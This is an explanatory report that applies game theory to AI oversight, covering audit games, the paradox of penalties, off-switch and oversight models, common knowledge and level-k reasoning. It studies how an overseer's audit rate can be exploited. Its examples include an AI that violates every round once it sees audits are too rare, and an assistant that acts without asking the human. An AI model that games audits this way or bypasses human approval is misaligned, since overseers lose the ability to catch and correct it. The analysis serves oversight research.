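# How far common-knowledge equilibrium assumptions mislead analyses of AI oversight

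## What does an equilibrium analysis of AI oversight assume that each side knows?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results for each party depend on what the others do. AI safety researchers use it to study oversight, in which an overseer (a person, a team or another computer system) checks what an AI does and can stop or correct it. The overseer's best rate of checking depends on how often the AI misbehaves, and whether the AI gains by misbehaving depends on how often it is checked. The analysis usually ends in an equilibrium, a pair of behaviours that neither side would gain by changing alone. The analyst uses it to predict how often the overseer will check, how often the AI will misbehave, and what effect a heavier penalty would have.

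The analyst normally assumes that both sides know the rules and the stakes, reason well, and somehow have a correct idea of what the other will do. Real overseers have only read some logs and run some tests, so they are guessing at what an AI's behaviour aims at, and the AI may understand them no better. This matters much more for some conclusions than for others, so it helps to set out the standard argument first, including all its numbers.

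In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, on a scale where averages make sense. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, as in "audit one round in five, at random". An AI's strategy is its policy, the rule that turns its inputs into actions. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest average payoff, given what it believes the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

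An analysis can refer to an AI's payoff without assuming that the AI wants anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "incentivized" operationally to mean that the training signal locally raises the probability of a behaviour.

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, each perhaps thinking that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although the students learn nothing new about the instructor, only about each other.

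### The audit game

An AI does a task in rounds. In each round it either complies with its instructions or violates them, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut. The overseer must decide whether to audit before seeing which the AI has done. The overseer loses 1 whenever it audits, and an audit stops any violation. It loses 10 if a violation goes undetected. The AI gains 2 from an undetected violation, loses 8 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 if it complies.

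| | AI complies | AI violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | overseer −1, AI 0 | overseer −1, AI −8 |
| Overseer does not audit | overseer 0, AI 0 | overseer −10, AI +2 |

These payoffs are made up for illustration, and the calculations based on them, here and below, are this report's own, so neither has the authority of a published result.

In any equilibrium, both the AI and the overseer must randomize, because no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the AI always complies, the overseer gains nothing by auditing and stops. If the overseer never audits, the AI violates. If the AI always violates, the overseer audits every time, and the AI then does better to comply.

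Suppose the AI violates with probability *v*. The overseer loses 1 by auditing, whatever the AI does, and loses 10*v* on average by not auditing. If 10*v* were more than 1, the overseer would audit every round, and if it were less, the overseer would never audit. Either way, the two sides would again keep changing their choices in response to each other. The overseer will randomize between auditing and not auditing only when the two expected losses are equal, at *v* = 1/10.

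An audit happens with probability *a*. A violation gives the AI a payoff of 2 if there is no audit and −8 if there is one, so its expected payoff is 2 − 10*a*. Complying gives 0. The AI will mix only when these are equal, which means 2 − 10*a* = 0, or *a* = 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2.

So at equilibrium the overseer audits 20% of rounds and the AI violates in 10% of them. Violations go undetected in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of rounds. The overseer's average payoff is −1, with −0.2 from audits and −0.8 from missed violations. The AI's average payoff is 0.

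Oddly, each side's rate in this solution depends only on the other side's payoffs. The audit rate of 0.2 comes from the AI's payoffs, 2 and 8, and the violation rate of 0.1 comes from the overseer's, 1 and 10. Most of what is surprising about such games follows from this dependence.

### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the overseer's organisation decides that violations are too common and raises the AI's loss on being caught from 8 to 18. The AI is now indifferent between violating and complying when 2 − 20*a* = 0, so the audit rate halves to 10%. The violation rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on the overseer's payoffs, which haven't changed. Undetected violations rise from 8% of rounds to 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The overseer's payoff is still −1, because it saves 0.1 on audits and loses 0.1 in extra damage.

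The result comes from the literature on inspection games. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), this literature began with the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s and spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The best-known statement of the result is in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), where the political scientist Tsebelis modelled drivers deciding whether to speed and police deciding whether to enforce the limit. He proved that a higher penalty leaves the equilibrium rate of violation unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement. He restated the claim in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

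Tsebelis described a mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat an opponent who responds to your behaviour as a fixed probability. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the decision doesn't affect the weather, but a driver who treats the chance of meeting the police the same way makes a mistake, because the police respond to how people drive. An analyst who assumes that the police check at a fixed rate will conclude that a bigger fine reduces violations. Tsebelis allowed that it does for a while, until the police notice the better behaviour and relax.

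Rewarding compliance doesn't reduce violations in his model either. Adding 1 to the AI's payoff for every round in which it complies would change its condition to 2 − 10*a* = 1, which again halves the audit rate and leaves violations at 10%. The violation rate changes only if the *overseer's* payoffs change. If each audit reduced the overseer's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, the equilibrium violation rate would drop to 5%.

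Agarwal and colleagues arrive at the same structure for language model training. One model, the solver, produces answers, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to escalate them for a fuller check. At their mixed equilibrium, the audit probability is the solver's extra gain from misaligned answers divided by the gap between its reward for a good verdict and its punishment for a bad one. A wider gap therefore reduces auditing, while the share of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. With a gain of 2, a gap of 10, a reward of 10 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, their formulas give the same 20% and 10% as the audit game.

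Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and half could pay to inspect. Each person made 15 decisions under a low punishment and 15 under a high one. In equilibrium, theft would stay at 50% under both, while inspection would fall from 83% to 20%. Inspection did fall, though by much less than predicted. Contrary to the prediction, theft fell as well, if anything more strongly. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, which seems to draw on the same 196 people, adds that they learned only slowly.

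Evidence from outside the laboratory is too mixed to settle the question, and the model itself can be amended. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) broke the payoffs of Tsebelis's game into their components, rebuilt them from empirical findings, and concluded that severity may affect offending after all. The paradox holds only if the penalty affects the AI's payoff and nobody else's. If the heavier penalty also lowers the overseer's payoff by a further 1 each time it catches a violation, perhaps because the AI has to come out of service for retraining, the violation rate in the audit game rises from 10% to 1/9, about 11%.

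### Payoffs, rationality and strategies

Rauhut and Junker also question whether players know their opponents' payoffs, and whether they are clever enough to set their own mixture exactly at the point where the opponent is indifferent. These doubts bear on oversight more than the laboratory numbers do. The two requirements are separate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third in describing how people come to follow an equilibrium, which is common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality, and of their intentions to follow that equilibrium. Removing these requirements one at a time in the audit game shows what each does.

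The analysis first assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. To calculate the audit rate of 20%, the overseer needs to know that the AI gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one. Even a small error can do great harm if the overseer underestimates the gain. If the true gain is 3 but the overseer believes it is 2 and keeps auditing at 20%, a violation earns the AI 3 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average. An AI that knows the audit rate will then violate in every round. Undetected violations rise from 8% of rounds to 80%, and the overseer's payoff falls from −1 to −8.2. Overestimating the gain slightly does no such harm. If the true gain is 1.9, the AI never violates, and the overseer loses only the 0.2 it spends on audits.

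Rationality here means only that a player picks a best response to what it believes. An AI might violate in 30% of rounds because of a quirk of its training, however often it is audited. The 20% audit rate was meant to leave a calculating opponent indifferent, so it serves no purpose against this policy. The overseer would lose an average of 2.6 per round, 0.2 from audits and 2.4 from damage, compared with 1 if it audited every round.

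The assumption that each side knows the other's *strategy* is the strangest of them and the easiest to overlook. If the overseer believes that the AI violates in 9% of rounds, its best response is never to audit, and if it believes 11%, its best response is always to audit. The equilibrium audit rate of 20% is a best response only if the overseer believes the violation rate is exactly 10%. At that point it is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it has no reason to choose 20% over any other rate.

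Knowing the payoffs and that the other side is rational is not enough to give either side that belief. An overseer might reason that the AI expects an audit and will therefore comply, so no audit is needed this round. The AI might reason that the overseer expects compliance and won't audit, and so violate. Both are right about the payoffs and about the other's rationality, but the overseer's conjecture (its belief about what the AI will do) is wrong, and the overseer loses 10.

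Tsebelis thought his result was more robust than this suggests. He argued that it holds when each player knows only its own payoffs, and also when the players are not strategic and gradually shift toward whichever action has given them higher payoffs. The first argument shows that play approaches the equilibrium as uncertainty about payoffs approaches zero, so it offers little support when an overseer is quite unsure what an AI's training has rewarded. Agarwal and colleagues are more cautious about the second. They note that the mixed equilibrium of their game is in general not a stable attractor, so players who adjust step by step need not settle there. The game would also be different if the overseer could bind itself to an audit rate and announce it in advance.

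### Where published oversight models make the assumption

Papers that model oversight tend to state the common-knowledge assumption in a line without discussing it further, as is normal in the field. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) defines its model and then lists, among other assumptions, "the standard assumption that the game structure is common knowledge".

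Garber and colleagues' model extends the Off-Switch Game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An AI assistant can act immediately, wait for a human to approve the action or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off. In the 2017 version, the human knows everything relevant, and an assistant unsure of her preferences always has reason to wait. Garber and colleagues let each side see only part of the situation, but both still receive the same payoff. They then look for optimal policy pairs, which have the highest expected payoff for the two together. Because the two policies are chosen together, the analysis assumes that the two sides' strategies fit each other, as well as that their payoffs match.

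In one of the paper's examples, which concerns deleting files, the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code has a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code has a payoff of −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the optimal pair of strategies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. The example illustrates the paper's central finding that an assistant acting in the human's interests may still bypass a perfectly rational human.

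The assistant's half of that plan depends on its knowing what the human can see. If it wrongly believes that she can also see the code type, it will judge waiting best in every case, because it expects her to approve exactly the good combinations. She cannot see the code type, so the pair's average payoff drops back to 1 (again this report's own arithmetic, using Garber and colleagues' payoffs). In this example, the false belief makes the assistant defer more. An analysis that assumes common knowledge of the game structure rules out this error by assumption.

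Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, assumes that each side knows less. The model builds partly on the Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati, which has no private information. In Tong's version, the human privately knows what she values, and the AI privately knows how good its proposed action is. The AI may play (act) or ask for review, and the human can choose to trust or oversee it only if it asks. Both sides still start from the same prior, which gives a probability for each combination of private facts, and the belief that an outsider would form from the public record is common knowledge at every round.

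Tong's worked example is set in a warehouse. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The action is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Her prior probability of a hazard is 0.30, so she expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 from letting the robot proceed. She would intervene only if she put the probability of a hazard above 430/1270, about 0.34. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and intervening carries none.

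Suppose she judges by her prior and treats a request for review as uninformative. She will then trust the robot even if it asks. The robot can work this out, so it does not ask, saves the 100, and brings down the shelf. This result depends on the common prior, because the robot has to know that her prior is 0.30. If it thought her prior was 0.40, it would expect her to intervene and would spend the 100 to ask. She would then allow the grasp anyway, for a total of −940.

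Now let both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. A request then moves her belief from 0.30 to certainty, she halts the grasp, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. The robot is unsure whether it faces this operator or one who would not mind the hazard, and it gives each a probability of one half. Even so, Tong calculates, the agreed protocol is worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round on average over always playing. In a single round with these payoffs and this prior, the failure remains for as long as the operator reads nothing into a request. (Over many rounds the operator can also learn about the robot by watching shelves fall.)

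If the operator understands what a request means but the robot is convinced that she does not, the robot still expects her to ignore the request and stays silent. The robot has the private information that could have saved the shelf, and the operator is ready to act on it, but the robot does not know that she would understand the request.

Tong compares a request that carries no information with one that both sides fully understand, but further arithmetic on the same payoffs suggests that this example needs far less than common knowledge of the protocol. The robot gains by asking as soon as it thinks there is a 24% chance that an operator who minds the hazard will read the request as a warning, since 0.24 × 0.5 × 840 is just over 100. The operator should halt the grasp even if she believes the robot also asks in up to 83% of the cases where the shelf is sound, because her prior was already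 so close to the threshold.

Much of that tolerance comes from the shared payoff. Tong's robot loses 840 when the operator does, so it has no motive to mislead her. In the audit game, the AI gains its 2 only when the overseer doesn't audit, so the overseer has no comparable reason to believe what the AI tells it.

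## How much shared knowledge does equilibrium need, and what is left without it?

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two players can reach an equilibrium without common knowledge. The players need a single layer of knowledge about each other's beliefs, which an overseer may find just as hard to get. Game theorists had long assumed that equilibrium required a great deal of common knowledge. Robert Aumann himself wrote in 1987 that the common-knowledge assumption "underlies all of game theory", a claim he withdrew in 1995.

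### What two players have to know

Their paper opens by observing that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows the other's strategy, then the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't require either player to know the other's payoffs. For example, an overseer that somehow knew the AI's exact violation rate would not need to know what the AI gains from violating.

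The main theorem covers two players who are each unsure what the other will do. Each holds only a conjecture, which assigns a probability to each of the other's actions. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to know that the other knows any of this. "Know" here means "assign probability 1 to".

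The proof is short in the audit game. Suppose the overseer thinks the AI might comply or might violate. The overseer knows that the AI is rational, knows its payoffs, and knows how likely the AI thinks an audit is. It can therefore consider both actions possible only if both are best responses to that belief, which requires the AI to put the chance of an audit at exactly 20%. By the same reasoning from the AI's side, the overseer must put the chance of a violation at 10%. Neither can be certain of what the other will do. If the overseer were sure of a violation, the AI would know this and be sure of an audit, so it would comply. The overseer could work this out, so it could not have been sure of a violation.

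This result describes beliefs and doesn't imply that violations occur in 10% of rounds. An overseer who believes the chance of a violation is exactly 10% is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it could rationally audit every round. The AI's belief that the chance of an audit is 20% would then be badly wrong, although every condition of the theorem would still hold in each round taken alone. To infer the actual rates from the beliefs, the analyst must also assume that the beliefs are accurate.

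An overseer can't learn the AI's conjecture from a record of its behaviour alone. If the overseer has checked 200 rounds and found 20 violations, the observed rate is 10%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 6.5% to 15%, and the overseer's best response changes in the middle of that range. The theorem also requires knowledge of what the AI expects, which a longer record wouldn't supply. A rational AI with these payoffs complies whenever it believes the chance of an audit is above 20%, so a thousand compliant rounds are consistent with an AI that expects an audit one time in four or one that expects an audit every time.

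Aumann and Brandenburger think people sometimes know each other's conjectures. In their example, a woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they "don't want to make too much of it". An AI could be in the buyer's position. Developers publish reports on how often their models misbehaved in tests, and a later model trained on those reports may have a fair idea of what its overseer expects.

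The overseer's side is harder, even though the overseer can read the model's weights, the numbers set by training. With the weights, it can calculate the probability of each possible output for a given input. That comes close to knowing the AI's strategy for that input, and it is more than any police force knows about a driver. But the overseer can do this only for inputs it thinks to try, and the weights don't list the probability the model assigns to an audit. Researchers would have to infer that probability. They would also have to infer the payoffs, because the reward a developer wrote for training may differ from what the finished policy acts on.

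Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem has much stronger conditions when there is a third player, as there is in many oversight arrangements. For example, a second model may monitor the AI while a human decides whether to rely on the monitor. With three or more players, the theorem needs *common* knowledge of the conjectures. It also needs a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that no finite number of layers of mutual knowledge is enough.

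In their example, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and Matt chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their choices match. In equilibrium the choices match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But Matt can believe that each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails and that their choices match three times in four, which makes the bet worth 2.25. Everyone is rational and knows everyone's conjectures, yet these conjectures are not an equilibrium. Similarly, a human relying on a monitor can correctly estimate how often the AI commits violations and how often the monitor fails, but be wrong about how often the two happen together.

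### Common knowledge of rationality alone

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies remain possible when payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge but their conjectures are not assumed to be known. These are the rationalizable strategies, and they are found by eliminating actions in rounds. The first round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other player. Each later round removes every action that is a best response only to beliefs that give some weight to actions already removed. The process stops when no more actions can be removed.

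In the audit game, each action is a best response to beliefs on one side of the 10% or 20% threshold, so no action can be eliminated. All four are therefore rationalizable, and any combination of them can occur between two players whose rationality is common knowledge.

An overseer can justify auditing with an endless chain of reasons. It audits because it expects a violation. It expects a violation because it thinks the AI expects no audit, and it thinks the AI expects no audit because it thinks the AI believes the overseer expects compliance. The overseer would expect compliance if it thought the AI expected an audit, which brings the chain back to its start. Bernheim justified strategies with cycles of this kind, though he admitted that such definite forecasts are unrealistic and that he used them to make the idea easy to follow.

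The paradox of penalties also disappears. Raising the penalty lowers the AI's threshold but rules out no action. Common knowledge of rationality therefore doesn't imply either that a heavier penalty leaves violations unchanged or that it reduces them.

Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, makes the same point with an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover, and Professor Moriarty is chasing him in another. Each can stop at Canterbury or go on, and Holmes wants to be where Moriarty is not. The only equilibrium is mixed, and it gives Holmes a 52% chance of escape. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty's train goes past. Hammond suggests that Holmes may have done better than 52% by predicting what Moriarty would do. He argues that unless the players have good reason to share the particular expectations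 behind an equilibrium, it deserves no more attention than any other rationalizable combination of strategies.

Shared expectations can come from a shared background. Bernheim borrows Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a local meeting a tourist has no obvious place to go. A language model may well share its overseer's sense of what is obvious, because it learned from human writing. That would help the two coordinate in a case like Schelling's. It would help much less in the audit game, where no choice is obvious and each side does badly if the other can predict it.

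Rationalizability gives firm answers in some games. Suppose each audit also produced information worth 1.5 to the overseer, so that auditing had a net payoff of +0.5 instead of −1. The overseer would then audit regardless of what it believed about the AI. An AI that knew the overseer's payoffs and knew that the overseer was rational would comply. Neither player has to know the other's conjecture, and the overseer doesn't have to know the AI's payoffs. Longer chains of elimination require more knowledge. In a four-move game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, the first mover needs several layers of knowledge about what the other player knows.

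### When almost common knowledge is not enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even if real players could have many layers of knowledge, that may not be near enough to common knowledge, which requires infinitely many. Here is a slightly simplified version of the game, moved to an oversight setting, with numbers chosen for illustration.

An overseer and an AI run a plant together. On 20% of days there is a fault, and then both should switch to a backup procedure. If both switch during a fault, each gains 1. Anyone who switches alone, or when there is no fault, loses 2. Anyone who doesn't switch gets 0. Only the overseer can see the fault. When there is one, their computers exchange messages automatically. The overseer's computer notifies the AI's, the AI's computer confirms, the overseer's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance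 of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

Suppose the AI has received nothing. Either there is no fault (80% of days) or there is one and the message went missing (2%). The AI is therefore about 98% sure that there is no fault, and it stays put.

Suppose the overseer has seen a fault but received no confirmation. Either its message got lost (probability 0.10), or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the AI received no message is therefore 0.10/0.19, or about 53%, and an AI that received no message doesn't switch. By switching, the overseer would get at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.59, so it doesn't switch either, even though it has seen the fault.

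An AI that has received the message, sent its confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds. There is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost, in which case the overseer is in the position just described and doesn't switch. So the AI doesn't switch either. The argument repeats for any number of messages. About a third of the time at least ten messages get through, and then the overseer knows that the AI knows that the overseer knows, and so on for ten steps, but still neither of them switches. If the fault were common knowledge, switching together would be an equilibrium worth 1 to each. A better network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a million goes missing, the player waiting for a reply still thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was the one that got lost. *Faulty Communication* later found that the conclusion also holds with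 more realistic timing and with more than two players.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replied that we should measure how close people are to common knowledge by common *p*-belief, not by counting layers. A fact is common *p*-belief when each person puts its probability at *p* or higher, each is also at least that confident that all the others do, and so on without end. In the plant, the fault does not become common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.47, however many messages arrive, but switching makes sense only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure that the other will switch.

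An alarm that both players can hear could replace the e-mails. It never sounds without a fault, and each player independently misses it 5% of the time. A player who hears it is 95% sure that the other did too, so switching in response is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, provided the other does the same. Neither player ever knows that the other has heard the alarm, so they have fewer layers of knowledge than after two e-mails, but they can still coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reached a similar result by adding a mediator who informs both players symmetrically.

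Roughly, Monderer and Samet proved that if the payoffs are very likely to be common *p*-belief, with *p* close to 1, then an equilibrium of the game with known payoffs has a near-equivalent in the game where payoffs are uncertain. They also proved that if two people start from the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common *p*-belief, those estimates can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, tightened this limit to 1 − *p*, which is five percentage points at *p* = 0.95. It's doubtful that an overseer and a trained model start from the same prior in any useful sense.

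An overseer could aim for something like the alarm. If it writes "we audit one round in five, at random" into the instructions that the AI receives with every task, the model sees the text, the overseer knows that it does, and the model can probably tell who wrote it. But the model may not believe it. A model that has seen false claims about monitoring during tests might give this one a probability of 70%, and then the audit rate cannot be common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.7. Training data would work less well, because the overseer can't easily tell whether the model learned anything from a page about its audit rules, and may have changed the rules since training ended.

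Common *p*-belief addresses doubts about the *payoffs*. Monderer and Samet start with an equilibrium and ask whether a little doubt destroys it, so their result doesn't help an overseer that has no idea what the AI expects.

### How far a remote belief can move the prediction

Suppose it is possible, however far-fetched, that training has given the AI a policy of violating no matter what the overseer does. An overseer sure that it faced such an AI would audit. An AI with the ordinary payoffs, if sure that it faced that overseer, would comply. An overseer sure that it faced this compliant AI would not audit, an AI sure that it would not be audited would violate, and an overseer sure of that violation would audit.

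The chain can be any length, and everyone in it has only one rationalizable action. Two adjacent overseers far along it are both right about the AI's payoffs, right that the AI is right about theirs, and right in the same way through dozens of further layers. Yet one audits and the other doesn't, because of a mistaken belief about other beliefs, at a depth that no one could measure.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that this problem extends beyond one game. A small change to a player's beliefs can make any of the player's rationalizable actions the only rationalizable one, where "small" allows large changes in very remote layers of belief. The only predictions robust to such changes are therefore those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. In the audit game every action is rationalizable,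 so neither the 20% nor the 10% is robust. The prediction that an overseer paid to audit will audit is robust.

The theorem depends on a "richness" condition. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, describes it as relaxing essentially all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs, and argues that this is a stricter test than necessary in many settings. That seems right for two firms in a regulated auction, where some facts about payoffs are beyond doubt. The argument applies less well to AI oversight, because the chain above starts from an AI that violates regardless of audits, and an overseer worried about what training has produced can hardly treat it as common knowledge that the AI isn't like that.

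### Does common knowledge matter as much as this suggests?

The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks that theorists have made far too much of common knowledge. His dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, challenges the argument that people must have it because it best explains how they behave. One of his examples is similar to the e-mail game. Two generals can beat an enemy only if both attack, and they can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. According to the usual argument, they never attack, because whoever sent the last message can't be sure that it arrived. Lederman imagines them exchanging seventeen messages, still not attacking, and then having to explain their decision to the king.

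Lederman argues that real generals would attack, and that a simpler psychology explains why. The numbers from the plant support this. To switch after seventeen messages, the overseer needs to be only two-thirds sure that the AI will switch too. The argument against switching works only if each side is certain that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning, and hardly anyone would be certain of that about a colleague. Once each side expects the other to switch, both are right to switch. Lederman would keep the standard models, which he thinks show the structure of a situation clearly, but he objects to treating their simplifying assumptions as facts about what people know.

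He is persuasive about cases like these, in which both sides want the same result and a rough expectation comes true once they share it. Much of AI oversight may be like that, including Tong's warehouse, where a modest chance of being understood was enough to make the robot's warning worth sending. In the audit game, however, whichever action both sides expect the AI to take, the overseer's response gives the AI a reason to take the other one.

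## What do level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models predict instead?

People stop following the audit game's circular reasoning at some point, usually early, and level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models use that stopping point to predict what they do. Neither model requires common knowledge, because each player best-responds to a belief about the other that may be wrong.

In the level-k model, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule without thinking about the other side. Modellers usually suppose that it picks each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on:

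strategy at level k = best response to the opponent's strategy at level k − 1

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed the belief. Their level-k player thinks that opponents are spread over all the lower levels, in fractions that follow a Poisson distribution with average level τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

A level-k player can't imagine anyone at its own level or above, but it knows the relative sizes of the groups below. It therefore believes that the share of its opponents at each lower level h is

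g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

and best-responds to that mixture. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. A level-2 player sees only the first two groups, so it thinks that 40% of its opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The Poisson form makes each further level rarer relative to the one before, which Camerer and colleagues defend on the ground that every extra step takes up more working memory.

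### The experiments with people

The best-known evidence comes from a game in which a person's choice shows how many steps of reasoning they took. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked classroom groups of 15 to 18 people to each write down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. For 67 of the participants, the multiple was two-thirds. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to choose 0, because it makes no sense to choose a number above 67, so it makes no sense to choose one above 44, and so on down. Someone who starts from an average of 50 chooses 33 after one step and 22 after two.

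In the first round nobody in these sessions chose 0, and the average was about 37. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps from 50, and no more than 10% were at three or more steps. The best choice would have been about 25, so anyone who worked out the equilibrium and played it would have lost to people who thought two steps ahead.

The groups played four rounds, with the results written on the blackboard after each, and the numbers they chose fell towards 0. Nagel found no sign that people had learned to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps. People seemed to be correcting the error they had just made.

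Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 other games and got a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between about 1 and 2.2. They recommend 1.5 as a default. But τ depends on who is playing. In guessing games like Nagel's, it was about 1 for a group of chief executives, 3 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists.

The case against equilibrium is weaker for the 22 games in their data with mixed equilibria, the type the audit game belongs to. Both theories were fairly accurate in these games, and the cognitive hierarchy improved on equilibrium only a little. But someone who had used equilibrium to forecast opponents, and best-responded to the forecast, would have earned slightly less than the participants did. With the cognitive hierarchy, they would have gained about a third of the extra earnings possible with perfect foresight.

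In a typical game of this group, one player in equilibrium chooses an option two-thirds of the time, although its payoff is never above zero. People chose it 28% of the time. As in the audit game, a player's equilibrium mixture depends on the other side's payoffs, while people seem to look at their own first.

Equilibrium can also accurately predict a group's behavior when none of its members hold equilibrium beliefs. Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which people simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The number who enter is close to the equilibrium number, even on the first try and without communication. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, this happens because players who reason more deeply expect the others to enter too often or too rarely, and adjust their own entry to compensate. This requires a population with varied depths of reasoning,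 which an overseer facing one AI may not have.

### The audit game, level by level

The solutions here are again this report's own calculations. An overseer audits if it expects violations in more than 10% of rounds, and an AI violates if it expects audits in fewer than 20%. If level-0 players randomise evenly, the level-k model predicts the following.

| Level | Overseer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | audits half the time | violates half the time |
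| 1 | audits | complies |
| 2 | does not audit | complies |
| 3 | does not audit | violates |
| 4 | audits | violates |
| 5 | audits | complies |

Level 5 repeats level 1, so play cycles every four levels. Reasoning at a higher level does not make the overseer safer. An overseer at level 1 audits every round and never loses more than 1 a round. At level 2 or 3 it avoids that loss, but loses 10 a round if the AI is at level 3 or 4. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) raise the same concern about self-driving cars in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, because a level-k rule can lead to poor decisions when the other driver isn't at the level it assumes. Their car starts with a probability for each level and updates these probabilities by watching the other driver.

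The cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 produces no cycle, because every player above level 0 takes the level-0 players into account. A level-2 overseer believes that 40% of AIs act at random and the rest comply, so it expects violations in 20% of rounds and audits. Higher-level overseers believe that fewer AIs act at random, but they still expect violations in at least 11% of rounds, so they audit too. Every AI above level 0 expects an audit at least half the time and complies. Level-0 players make up 22% of each side and act at random, so half of the level-0 overseers don't audit and half of the level-0 AIs violate. The predicted rates are therefore 89% for auditing and 11% for violations.

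The table compares these figures with equilibrium. In the second row, the Poisson fractions are the same, but each player responds only to the level just below. Every row except the first averages over randomly paired overseers and AIs.

| Model | Rounds audited | Violations | Undetected violations | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20% | 10% | 8% | −1.00 |
| Level-k, average level 1.5 | 51% | 29% | 14% | −1.91 |
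| Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 | 89% | 11% | 1.2% | −1.01 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average level 3 | 40% | 2.5% | 1.5% | −0.55 |

Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 predict almost the same violation rate and almost the same payoff for the overseer, but for unrelated reasons. At equilibrium, the AI violates because it is exactly indifferent between violating and complying. In the cognitive hierarchy, every AI that thinks even one step ahead complies, so all the violations come from AIs that don't calculate at all. An analyst could not tell from the violation rate alone which model was right, and the two imply very different remedies.

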